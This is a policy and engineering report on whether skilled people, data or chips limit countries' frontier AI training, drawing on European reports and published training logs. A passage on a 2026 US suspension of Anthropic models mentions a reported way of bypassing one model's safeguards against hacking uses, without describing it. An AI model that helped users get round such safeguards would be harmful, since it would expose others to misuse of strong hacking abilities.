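# Talent, Data and Research Know-How as Limits on National Frontier AI Training

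## The dispute over what keeps states from training frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model that matches the most capable in the world at a given date. A few American companies train almost all of them, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. Many other governments want a frontier model of their own, or at least one that no foreign power can switch off, and most of them have started by buying chips. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts the cost of the European Union's planned "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres, at €20 billion, and notes that the United Arab Emirates might import up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year.

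Training a frontier model takes chips, people who know how to run a training job across thousands of them, and good data. People who build models and people who advise governments disagree about which of these is scarcest outside the United States and China, and so about what a government should fund first. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it, arguably more, arises because the two sides have different kinds of model in mind.

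### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in stages, each requiring different people and different amounts of hardware.

Data preparation comes before training. Engineers gather web pages, books, program code and other text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of this work requires ordinary computers and people with good judgement about text. Developers need AI chips when they use an existing model to filter the collection or to write more text (synthetic data).

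Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The model's parameters start at random values. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program compares these predictions with the actual next token. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and makes all those changes at once. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires a lot of knowledge of grammar and facts and some ability to reason.

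Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter in use per token, so training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10.8 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. One modern chip would need roughly a thousand years to do this. Engineers therefore spread the model and the data over thousands of chips, keep the chips in step with one another, and restart the run when some of them fail. This work requires specialist skill, which is a large part of what people mean by knowing how to train a model.

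A pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Post-training corrects this with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Negele and colleagues, the human part of post-training used to be mostly low-skilled labelling. Developers have since moved to methods that use far more computing power and rely heavily on synthetic data. The most valuable human contributions may now be specialised datasets written by experts and interactive environments where models can practise tasks and learn from the outcomes. Data is therefore becoming an input that itself depends on skilled labour and chips.

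*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) takes $480 million as the cost of the leading training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, and $3 billion as the cost of the leading chip cluster. Extending past growth rates, it projects $6.6 billion for the leading run and $20.6 billion for the leading cluster in 2028, but warns that this method is unreliable. The $480 million covers hardware and electricity but not staff. Estimates of this kind therefore show how much money a run needs, but not whether people or machines are harder to get.

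### The June 2026 suspension

The question mainly concerned specialists until June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported for *Fortune* that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, arguing that such a broad order left it no choice. Its older Claude models kept running.

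According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, which are meant to keep users from accessing the strong hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. The company considered the method narrow and thought users could get the same results from other public models.

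The suspension lasted less than three weeks. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, for the German broadcaster DW, that the department lifted the controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 was due back worldwide on July 1. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

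Much of the order's effect on the debate came from its timing. Days earlier, a group of AI researchers had published *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe becomes irrelevant because it missed the AI boom. According to Tech Policy Press, the scenario had placed a similar American cut-off in 2029.

The episode showed that access to someone else's frontier model can be revoked with only an afternoon's notice. It does not explain why other countries lack one. Its one connection to the supply of skilled people is a prediction by the AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Kahn quotes, that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home. Marcus said this within hours of the news, and it should be treated only as an early prediction.

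### Know-how or chips

Two days after the order, Stasenko and Langlais (2026), who head Pleias, one of the few independent AI labs in Europe, published *EU AI*, a forceful case for know-how as a limit. They argue that training a leading model is no longer a project with a beginning and an end. Methods have changed a lot since 2023 and 2024. Labs now build very sparse "mixtures of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on any one token. They train with low-precision numbers from the start and include records of AI agents carrying out long tasks in the training data. They also use existing models to build new ones. One model curates the data for the next, another generates practice environments, and another checks answers during reinforcement learning. These need not be the models that customers see.

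Buying chips gives a government none of this machinery, and Pleias says the skill behind it decays once a team stops practising. Stasenko and Langlais still think hardware matters, but they think Europe already has public compute through EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, and lacks knowledge. They count about ten competitive labs each in the United States and China and "maybe one or even none" in Europe.

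*Europe 2031* takes the contrary view, that talent cannot make up for a lack of chips. Many in Brussels had concluded that it could after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model came close to the frontier at what looked like a small fraction of the usual cost. *Europe 2031* argues that efficiency and compute "compound rather than substitute", because a developer with more chips finds more efficiency improvements and gets more out of each one. It adds that American limits on chip exports cap DeepSeek's own progress. Its first recommendation is therefore a huge programme of data centres, chips and energy, with the capital to pay for it.

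The hardware gap is large. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, but Negele and colleagues caution that the dataset behind those shares captures only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and counts government machines more fully than private ones. The more recent *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) estimates that Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Even if every confirmed and likely project goes ahead, it projects 3.2 million in Europe against at least 19.4 million in the United States in 2030. It names a lack of capital as the chief cause of Europe's lag. The EU's AI Office (2026) collected the views of more than 100 experts, and the most urgent priorities to emerge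 for the next two years were computing infrastructure and the energy to run it. Growth capital, legal certainty about training data, and talent were also on the list.

These sources are not all independent of one another. Maximilian Negele co-wrote *Europe 2031*, both reports on Europe's position and the multinational *Blueprint*. Pleias has an obvious interest in the view that Europe needs to fund experienced labs, and its post argues from practical experience and offers no measurements.

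The *Blueprint* takes a position between these two. Abecassis and colleagues treat compute, talent and data as the core inputs and want middle-sized countries to pool all three. They think the pooled existing and planned capacity would probably be enough to produce frontier models within the next few years, though keeping up after that would take much more money. Their evidence on talent is thinner. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China, and infer that many could be called home. But a citation count is weak evidence of who has run a large training job, and the 87 would include a researcher who left Canada for a California lab fifteen years ago.

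Pleias and *Europe 2031* also disagree less directly than the rhetoric suggests. Pleias wants Europe to build models, while *Europe 2031* doubts that Europe can still compete in large language models. One of its writers told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, that Europe should assume by default that it has lost that contest. *Europe 2031* wants data centres on European soil largely because, as its *Compute Forecast* argues, a foreign company or government will hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts much of the world's compute. That argument can be right even if Pleias is right about what it takes to train a model.

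### What "binding" means, and for which goal

Both sides speak loosely of bottlenecks. Almost every country is short of every input, and a finance minister cannot tell from a list of shortages where to spend the next billion. A more useful concept is the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise the result most for the same cost, given the other inputs. If R is the result, xᵢ the amount of input i and pᵢ its cost per unit, the binding constraint is the input for which (∂R/∂xᵢ)/pᵢ is largest. pᵢ has to include delay and political effort as well as money, since a permit for a power line or an export licence may take longer to get than the funds.

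Which input most limits a developer depends on the other inputs it has, so neither Meta nor DeepSeek shows what limits AI development in general. Meta has had abundant chips and data, but Abecassis and colleagues suggest that it struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. DeepSeek had the researchers, but when it released its next model in 2026 it was still about six months behind the Americans and, according to *Europe 2031*, admitted that it lacked the compute to serve the model widely. If both accounts are correct, Meta would have gained more than DeepSeek from another top researcher and less from another chip.

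The answer also depends on what a state is trying to get:

- *A competent model from scratch.* The developer starts from random weights, takes none from anyone else's model, and ends with something useful. It need not rank high.
- *A strong open-weight model.* Anyone may download the trained parameters, and the model holds its own against the best others of that kind.
- *A frontier model*, level with the best in the world, open or closed.

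The first of these targets is roughly fixed. The other two move, so a developer that reaches either must keep improving to stay there. Europe as a whole reached the first some time ago, chiefly through the French company Mistral. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues reported that Mistral's most advanced model scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 85.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. They estimated that Mistral was 6–12 months behind the best American and Chinese models, and Stasenko and Langlais wrote in June 2026 that the lag had grown considerably over the past year. The dispute for the EU is therefore about the two moving targets, while countries without a developer like Mistral face a different dispute.

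A government whose only worry is a repeat of June 2026 may not need to train anything. It could download a foreign open-weight model and run it at home, and nobody could switch that copy off. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences can restrict use (Meta's Llama prohibits most military applications) and that security agencies will press developers to stop releasing open models once they become dangerous enough. The second objection seems stronger because downloaded models cannot replace future ones, but it is a forecast. None of the three goals would make a country self-sufficient. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no state can control the full chain, from minerals and chips to applications.

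### A simple model of effective compute

A short formula makes it possible to compare chips with skill on one scale:

effective compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × compute multiplier

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak used to train the model; the rest is lost while chips wait for data, for one another or for repairs. The compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method or better data reduces the compute needed for the same result, so a multiplier of 3 cuts it to a third. Money buys chips, peak speed and, within limits, time, but utilisation depends mostly on engineers, and the multiplier on researchers and data.

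In a hypothetical example, a national lab trains for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its inexperienced engineers reach 15% utilisation, and its recipe has a multiplier of 1. The product is 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train the 200-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. The lab can either double its chips or find people who raise utilisation to 40% and the multiplier to 3.

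| Invented case | Chips | Utilisation | Multiplier | Effective compute | Relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 15% | 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Twice the chips | 20,000 | 15% | 1 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| Better engineering and recipe | 10,000 | 40% | 3 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 8 |
| Both | 20,000 | 40% | 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 16 |
| Rival | – | – | – | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 100 |

Better utilisation contributes a factor of 40/15, or about 2.7, and the recipe a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 8. To get the same gain from chips alone, the lab would need 80,000 instead of 10,000. At $30,000 per installed chip, also an invented figure, the extra 70,000 would cost $2.1 billion. If the lab can get the better team and recipe for less than that, know-how is its binding constraint. A few dozen engineers are very unlikely to cost that much, provided they can be hired, which is the intuition behind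 Pleias's position.

Suppose a rival at the frontier has 100 times the lab's original effective compute. After the eightfold gain, the lab still trails by a factor of 12.5. Better utilisation cannot close much of that gap, because even a perfect 100%, which no real run reaches, would add only another factor of 2.5. The multiplier has no such ceiling, but the rival employs researchers too, so its multiplier will also rise. The lab would have to close most of the remaining gap with hardware. It would need 125,000 chips to draw level, compared with a million before the eightfold gain.

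The same lab can therefore face different limits depending on its goal. If a competent model takes 5 × 10²⁵ in effective compute, the better team can train one with the original chips, while the original team would fall short even with twice as many. To reach the frontier, the better team is necessary in practice but far from sufficient. Much depends on my assumption of a poor starting point. A lab already at 40% with a good recipe has used up the easy gains, so chips would limit it much earlier.

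### How the inputs depend on one another

A government cannot set each term in the formula separately, though the formula multiplies them as if it could. This makes it difficult to compare chips with skill.

Chips help produce the multiplier because researchers find better recipes largely through ablations, small experiments that change one choice at a time to measure its effect, and every ablation needs compute. Abecassis and colleagues point out that staying competitive takes several training runs in each generation of models, along with experiments and quick retries of what failed. Unlike the lab in the example, a real lab would have to reserve some of its 10,000 chips for this work, and a lab with few to spare would learn slowly. Chips also help produce data, and Negele and colleagues expect Europe's limited computing capacity to hold back its researchers in making synthetic data.

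Chips also help to produce skilled people, and Pleias's own evidence partly supports the other side on this point. Stasenko and Langlais describe the EuroHPC supercomputers as the one place where Europeans have built real expertise in large-scale distributed training. The engineers learned on machines the public had already paid for. Stasenko makes a similar point about data in a later essay, *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, arguing that open datasets without public compute end up feeding other people's closed systems.

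France, Germany and the European Commission announced a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 and planned to have it running by the end of March 2026, but it did not exist by then. *Europe 2031*, which presents its account of events up to mid-2026 as factual apart from two invented characters, says the initiative lacked the money to offer the compute and pay that attract top researchers, and the lack of such researchers made it hard to raise money. Buying the hardware first would not necessarily solve this problem. The think tank CEPS (2025) calls it misguided to expect new computing sites to draw talent to them, and recommends remote access so that researchers can use the machines without moving.

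Finally, labs use their best existing models to build the next ones. These models prepare data, write code and check answers, so part of the frontier rival's multiplier comes from a model that the national lab does not have. A commentary from the Brussels university VUB calls a top-level European model impossible, chiefly for this reason, and cites the trouble that Meta, Microsoft and xAI have had in keeping up with Anthropic and OpenAI. "Impossible" is too strong, because the argument shows that a lead tends to reinforce itself but not how quickly. Still, the three companies' trouble counts against the view that chips are enough, since none of them is short of money.

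The public consortium OpenEuroLLM, which is building open multilingual models for Europe, had experienced partners but still needed more compute. In its first year, it built software for training and testing models across several European clusters so that it would not rely on a single one. In March 2026, one of its leading figures, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, credited the partners' expertise for the progress so far and singled out securing more compute for the final models as a significant challenge (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

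## What experienced engineers do during pretraining

The expertise that Hajič credited is easier to judge from records of training runs than from general talk about talent. Three developers have published unusually frank records, which cover four models and mostly describe repair work. Meta trained OPT-175B, an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the winter of 2021–22 and followed it in 2024 with the far larger Llama 3. Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, trained the small SmolLM3 in 2025. That year, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, trained Apertus, a public model whose data and code anyone can inspect.

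### Measuring how much of the machine does useful work

Engineers call the utilisation term in the effective-compute formula model FLOP utilisation (MFU), and calculate it from the speed of the run:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

The top line is the rule of thumb from the previous section, expressed per second. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token, which in an ordinary "dense" model is all of them. Standard monitoring tools are a poor substitute for this calculation because they usually show a chip as fully busy even while it waits for another chip.

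Suppose a public project gets 768 Nvidia B200 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster's peak over the 90 days is 1.34 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia also advertises a peak twice as high, but it applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern, which is not normally the case in pretraining. A planner who uses the higher figure will overestimate how much training the cluster can do by a factor of two.

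| MFU | Useful operations in 90 days | Text a 70-billion-parameter model could read |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 12.8 trillion tokens |
| 15% | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 trillion tokens |

At 15% utilization, the project would need 240 days to do what a team at 40% does in 90. Neither team would come near the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Even at 100% utilization, which is impossible, this cluster would complete only about a third of that.

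### Small runs before the large one

A full-size run is too expensive to rehearse, so engineers train many small models and measure how the prediction error (the loss) falls as compute grows. They fit a curve, called a scaling law, to these results and extend it to predict the loss of the full-size run.

For Llama 3, Meta's team trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations, and found the best split between model size and amount of text at each budget. They then fitted a power law for the best number of training tokens, N* = A × C^α, where C is compute, and extended it to a budget 3,800 times larger than their biggest test. This gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters. The published constants, α = 0.53 and A = 0.29, give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, whereas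 an exponent of 0.538 gives roughly the published figure, so a difference in the third decimal place matters a great deal when extrapolating this far. Fortunately, a moderately wrong split between size and text does little harm to performance at large budgets, because the curve is quite flat around its optimum.

Badly misjudging the split between model size and training data wastes a lot of compute, and for a time the whole field made this mistake. An early scaling law favoured very large models, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Under the corrected law of 2022, a model of that size should have had 3.7 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The correction appeared while an international group was still training a similar open model. It was too late to choose a smaller model, and the group added 25 billion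 tokens of repeated text to a schedule of at most 410 billion, according to *BLOOM* (2022).

Developers also use test runs to set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that their schedule left no time to work out how the learning rate should change with model size. Lowering the rate towards the end of a run normally makes the loss fall faster, but it made no clear difference for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. The team's main hypothesis is that the peak rate was too low. If so, a run of about six million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) produced a weaker model than it could have, with no apparent fault in the logs.

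Inexperienced teams often leave the tests out of their budgets. Hugging Face's team ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, which took 115,200 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Debugging and a restart took another 46,080. A ministry that had budgeted only for the main run would have been short by 161,280 chip-hours, more than half of what that run used.

### Splitting the model across chips

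The parameters of the largest Llama 3 fill about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and training needs several times that for intermediate results. One Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once:

- *Data parallelism.* Copies of the model read different text and combine their corrections after every step.
- *Tensor parallelism.* Several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer. They exchange results constantly, so they should sit in the same server.
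- *Pipeline parallelism.* Each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its output to the next group, as on an assembly line.
- *Expert parallelism.* In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different "experts", and each token travels to the few it needs. If too many tokens want the same expert, the other chips wait.

Meta's main layout for Llama 3 used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 128). For very long texts, the team also split each text across chips.

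A poor layout does not crash the run. It just makes it slower, which is why beginners can miss it. A pipeline, for example, has idle time at the start and end of each batch, while the first pieces of work move down the line and the last ones drain out. Relative to working time, the idle time is

(P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where P is the number of pipeline stages, M the number of pieces into which engineers cut the batch, and V the number of separate blocks of layers on each chip. With 16 stages, 16 pieces and one block per chip, the ratio is 15/16, so the chips stand idle almost as long as they work. Giving each chip eight smaller blocks instead cuts the ratio to 15/128, or about 12%. The price is more traffic between chips, and the best compromise depends on the network. Meta's engineers wrote software to predict memory use and speed for each possible layout before they tried it.

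The Swiss team had to tune its network in a similar way. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training software was sending corrections in many small messages, each with a fixed delay. Engineers merged them into fewer, larger ones. They also traced a slowdown at large scale to control messages stuck behind ordinary traffic, and fixed the network software with the manufacturers' help. After this and other changes, each chip in a 4,096-chip job ran at about 80% of its speed in a 32-chip job. Each processed 723 tokens per second, which is an MFU of about 31% for a 70-billion-parameter model on these Nvidia GH200 chips.

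All four models are dense, so none of these teams had to balance experts across chips. The leading labs' newer sparse models also require this, so these records probably understate the work involved in frontier training today.

### Choosing the numerical precision

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the peak speed of recent Nvidia chips. But shorter numbers are less precise or cover a narrower range, and small errors can build up over a million training steps.

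Meta trained OPT in a 16-bit format with a narrow range, so the software multiplied the loss by an adjustable factor to keep tiny corrections to the model's weights from rounding to zero. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) noticed in *OPT* that this factor tended to crash to zero when training went wrong. For Llama 3, Meta used a 16-bit format with a wider range and added up the corrections in 32-bit numbers, which takes more memory but loses less precision.

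The Swiss team tried 8-bit arithmetic late in its run. Training sped up by about 26% and went well for roughly 300 billion tokens, but then the loss jumped and the team went back to 16 bits. If the team discarded the whole trial, it lost about 90,000 chip-hours. An 8-bit recipe that worked from the first day would have saved more than a million chip-hours. DeepSeek had already trained its V3 model in 8 bits, so the method was possible, but the Swiss team did not yet have a version it could trust. A short test would not have revealed the fault, which took roughly 300 billion tokens to appear.

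### Getting the cluster to run steadily

A cluster that passes its acceptance tests may still be unable to train a model. When the Apertus project began, CSCS already ran Alps, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its parts worked well separately but interfered with one another under months of full load. The operating system stored copies of files in the chips' own memory, so jobs ran out of space. A feature of the chip driver flooded some processors with interrupts. Other users' jobs slowed the shared disks. A Linux kernel bug that developers had patched in 2022 was still crashing servers because the newest kernel approved for Alps lacked the fix.

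To deal with these failures, CSCS staff moved the training data to flash drives, switched off the faulty driver feature, patched the driver to work around the kernel bug, and checked before each job that at least 90% of the memory on every server's chips was free. A novice would probably have blamed the training code for many of the failures. CSCS staff also blamed it at first for one set of start-up crashes, which a defective Nvidia library had caused.

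Small tests miss such faults because a small chance of failure on each server compounds across hundreds of servers. When CSCS later helped with reinforcement learning, one piece of software assigned communication ports at random, and a clash could stop a job from starting. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% at small scale and about 78% on 256 servers, close to what 256 independent chances of 0.6% would give (1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.79).

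Hugging Face's team had trained several models before SmolLM3, but training speed on its 384 H100s still collapsed within hours. The engineers listed what had changed since their last successful tests: a larger dataset, a longer schedule and possibly the state of the hardware. The collapse coincided with slow disk reads, and they found that the storage system was moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to remote storage during the run. They copied the data to every server, but speed still dropped sharply at times. The same drops occurred whichever server they tested on its own, which ruled out a broken machine. When they shortened the schedule, the drops became smaller. This pointed to the program that feeds text to the model, which was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps. They replaced that program with the one from their previous model.

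The replacement made the loss curve noisier. Someone remembered a similar bug from years earlier, and the team found that the program was reading long documents straight through, so one bad code file could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the text took about an hour per server. This is perhaps the clearest case of tacit knowledge in the records, because the clue came from someone's memory rather than a manual.

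### Failed chips and checkpoints

Chips in a training job work in lockstep, so a single failure usually stops all of them. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. The causes included 148 faulty chips, 72 chip memory failures, 54 software bugs and 35 network faults. About 78% of the interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause.

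The remedy is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training from which the job can resume. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes the work since the last copy. A standard approximation, the Young–Daly formula, balances the two:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and a failure comes every six hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes. The Swiss team saved every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. A beginner who saved every six hours on Meta's cluster would lose most of the work, because the job would run long enough to reach its next checkpoint only about one time in seven.

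The job also has to restart after hardware failures. OPT's engineers restarted theirs by hand at least 35 times in two months, each time pausing the run, testing the machines, removing the bad ones and resuming. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were another 70 or more automatic restarts, and the team replaced over 100 servers. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts more than 40 interruptions in a single two-week period of the run. *OPT-175B*, an independent page of notes on the run, estimates from the run's speed and dates that the job was training for only 52–59% of the time.

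Public projects have worked in much the same way. Spain's Salamandra team trained on a new cluster that had not yet entered regular service, and someone had to resubmit the job by hand after every error (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). Another open-model team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use because hardware failed almost every week (*LLM360 K2*, 2025). Hugging Face's team kept one spare server with the whole dataset already loaded, because loading it onto an empty server took an hour and a half.

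At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, the 768-chip cluster in the earlier example would stop about 33 times in 90 days. If the software restarts the job in 20 minutes each time, the project loses 11 hours in total. If each restart takes six hours because an engineer has to wake up and find the bad server, the project loses more than eight days.

### Loss spikes and silent errors

Training can go wrong even when every chip works. The loss normally falls slowly and fairly smoothly, but in a loss spike it jumps. It then either returns to its old path soon afterward or stays high, in which case the run has diverged.

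The training loss of Google's PaLM, a large model from 2022, spiked about twenty times even though its engineers capped the size of each correction. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes how they recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some batches of text. OPT's engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier point. They had to judge which point to use, looking for one where the adjustable factor described above was still healthy and where the signals in the model's last layer would shrink afterwards instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. A beginner who restarted from the most recent checkpoint might well have run into the same divergence again.

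This skill seems less scarce than it was. Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and did not have to intervene to correct a divergence. The Swiss run had no major spike in 15 trillion tokens, which surprised its team. Researchers have since published ways of making models more stable, and newcomers can copy them. Copying does not always work, though. When the Swiss researchers tested their design with settings that had been stable for OLMo 2, an American open model of 7 billion parameters, their version spiked several times early on.

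Silent data corruption is harder to notice because a damaged chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to this problem. In the Swiss run, the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model once came out as "not a number", the result of an impossible calculation. The team went back to a checkpoint and replayed the same text, and the run continued normally. This suggested a temporary hardware error, because a fault in the data or the recipe would probably have recurred. Without the replay, an engineer might delete good data or change a sound recipe.

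A chip that still works, but too slowly, can hold back thousands of others, and the delay looks like an ordinary network problem. Meta built tools that picked out the most suspicious groups of chips, so its engineers had to examine only a few.

### Whether to restart

SmolLM3's most expensive fault triggered no alarm. After the repairs to storage and data loading, the run went smoothly for two days, with the loss falling and benchmark scores rising. At about one trillion tokens, the engineers compared the scores with saved ones from their previous model, SmolLM2. The new model had 3 billion parameters and better data, but it was doing worse than the old 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same stage.

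The team had already tested nearly every change between the two models, so few possible causes of the gap remained. The old model fit on one chip, but the new one had to be split across two using tensor parallelism. They trained a small model both ways, and the split version did worse. The software had used the same random seed on both chips, so the two halves of each split layer started with correlated weights. The team fixed this with a few lines of code within a day of noticing the gap.

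They then had to decide whether to continue or discard a trillion tokens of training. Many problems, including most loss spikes, can be repaired mid-run, but this one had affected the model from its first step. The engineers expected that continuing would give them a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost, so they started again. The restart and the debugging together account for the 46,080 chip-hours mentioned earlier, or about $140,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the finished model did better than Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 at the same size and was competitive with some 4-billion-parameter models.

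A team on its first run would have had no earlier model to compare with. It could have used checkpoints from someone else's open model, as Hugging Face recommends, but it would have had to know that a smoothly falling loss is not enough to show that training is going well. Missing such a problem costs more on a larger cluster, while the engineer who can spot it costs the same. Three wasted days on 16,384 chips come to 1.2 million chip-hours, or $3.5 million at the same assumed rate.

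### Engineering and academic research

Little of this work resembles the research that earns citations in machine learning. A researcher looks for a new method and shows that it beats an old one, usually on a modest number of chips. An engineer in charge of a large run tries to make only changes that have already been tested, and succeeds if the run is uneventful.

The Swiss project needed both research and engineering skill to train with a new activation function, a small formula that the model applies inside each layer. The project's researchers devised the function, and in their tests it was among the most useful changes they made. Together with the other improvements, it let a 3-billion-parameter model reach the same loss with 30–40% fewer tokens. With certain versions of the software, however, it stopped the full-scale job from starting. CSCS engineers solved the problem by rewriting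 the function in low-level chip code, then made that code about 20% faster. Coles and colleagues conclude that stability and speed depended more on how drivers, memory, storage and network interacted than on the model's design.

Much of the Swiss expertise came from people who had spent years running supercomputers for climate and physics research. A country may therefore have more of this engineering skill than you would expect from its AI rankings.

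### How many people a run needs

Hugging Face thinks that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, given enough compute, with a few more for post-training and other specialities. The Apertus report credits 12 people with pretraining and another 16 with infrastructure, not counting the engineers at Nvidia and the manufacturer HPE who helped find bugs. A forum post entitled *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, which is a weak source, attributes OPT's 114-page logbook to nine people. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that Meta released the logbook partly to show how much human effort such a run takes.

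The figures differ partly because they count different people. Hugging Face's estimate covers the people who operate the run, and assumes that the cluster is reliable, the software tested and the data prepared. The Swiss credits also include people who had to make the cluster reliable, many of whom presumably had other duties. A government with a new machine should expect a number closer to the Swiss one for its first run, perhaps two or three dozen people, some of them on call at night, and fewer for each later run. Even the higher figure is small compared with the staff of a national laboratory. The difficulty is finding experience, because a dozen people who have never worked on a large run cannot replace the two or three who have.

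### Experience or budget

| Run | Chips | Training operations | MFU while running | Main recorded trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021–22 | 992 A100 | 3.2 × 10²³ | about 35% | At least 35 manual restarts in two months |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38–43% | 419 unexpected stops in 54 days |
| SmolLM3, 2025 | 384 H100 | 2.0 × 10²³ | about 30% | Fresh start after 1 trillion tokens |
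| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 2,048–4,096 GH200 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 31% | Months of unstable speed; failed 8-bit trial |

Some of these values are calculated from published speeds and model sizes. Zhang and colleagues report a peak speed for OPT that would imply 47%, but that speed appears to include arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory.

The best evidence that experience matters comes from comparing two training runs at Meta, which was rich during both. In 2021–22, its engineers restarted the 992-chip OPT run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Llama 3 used up to 16 times as many chips, but over 54 days only three incidents needed significant manual work. Software handled the rest, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. But Meta had also bought better equipment. Interruptions per chip fell to roughly a quarter of OPT's rate, and Llama 3 had a storage system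 of 7,500 servers that no university could match. Because Meta's spending and experience grew together, the logs don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Apertus comes closer to a controlled comparison. The same model's training speed on the same 2,048 chips varied widely before the repairs and was steady after them, and the repairs required skilled work but no additional AI chips. The engineers who made the repairs were running a complete large-scale training job on that machine for the first time, but they reached about the same MFU as Hugging Face's experienced team. A strong supercomputing staff with the manufacturers available to help can apparently learn this part of the job within one campaign, which took about eight months from intensive preparation to release.

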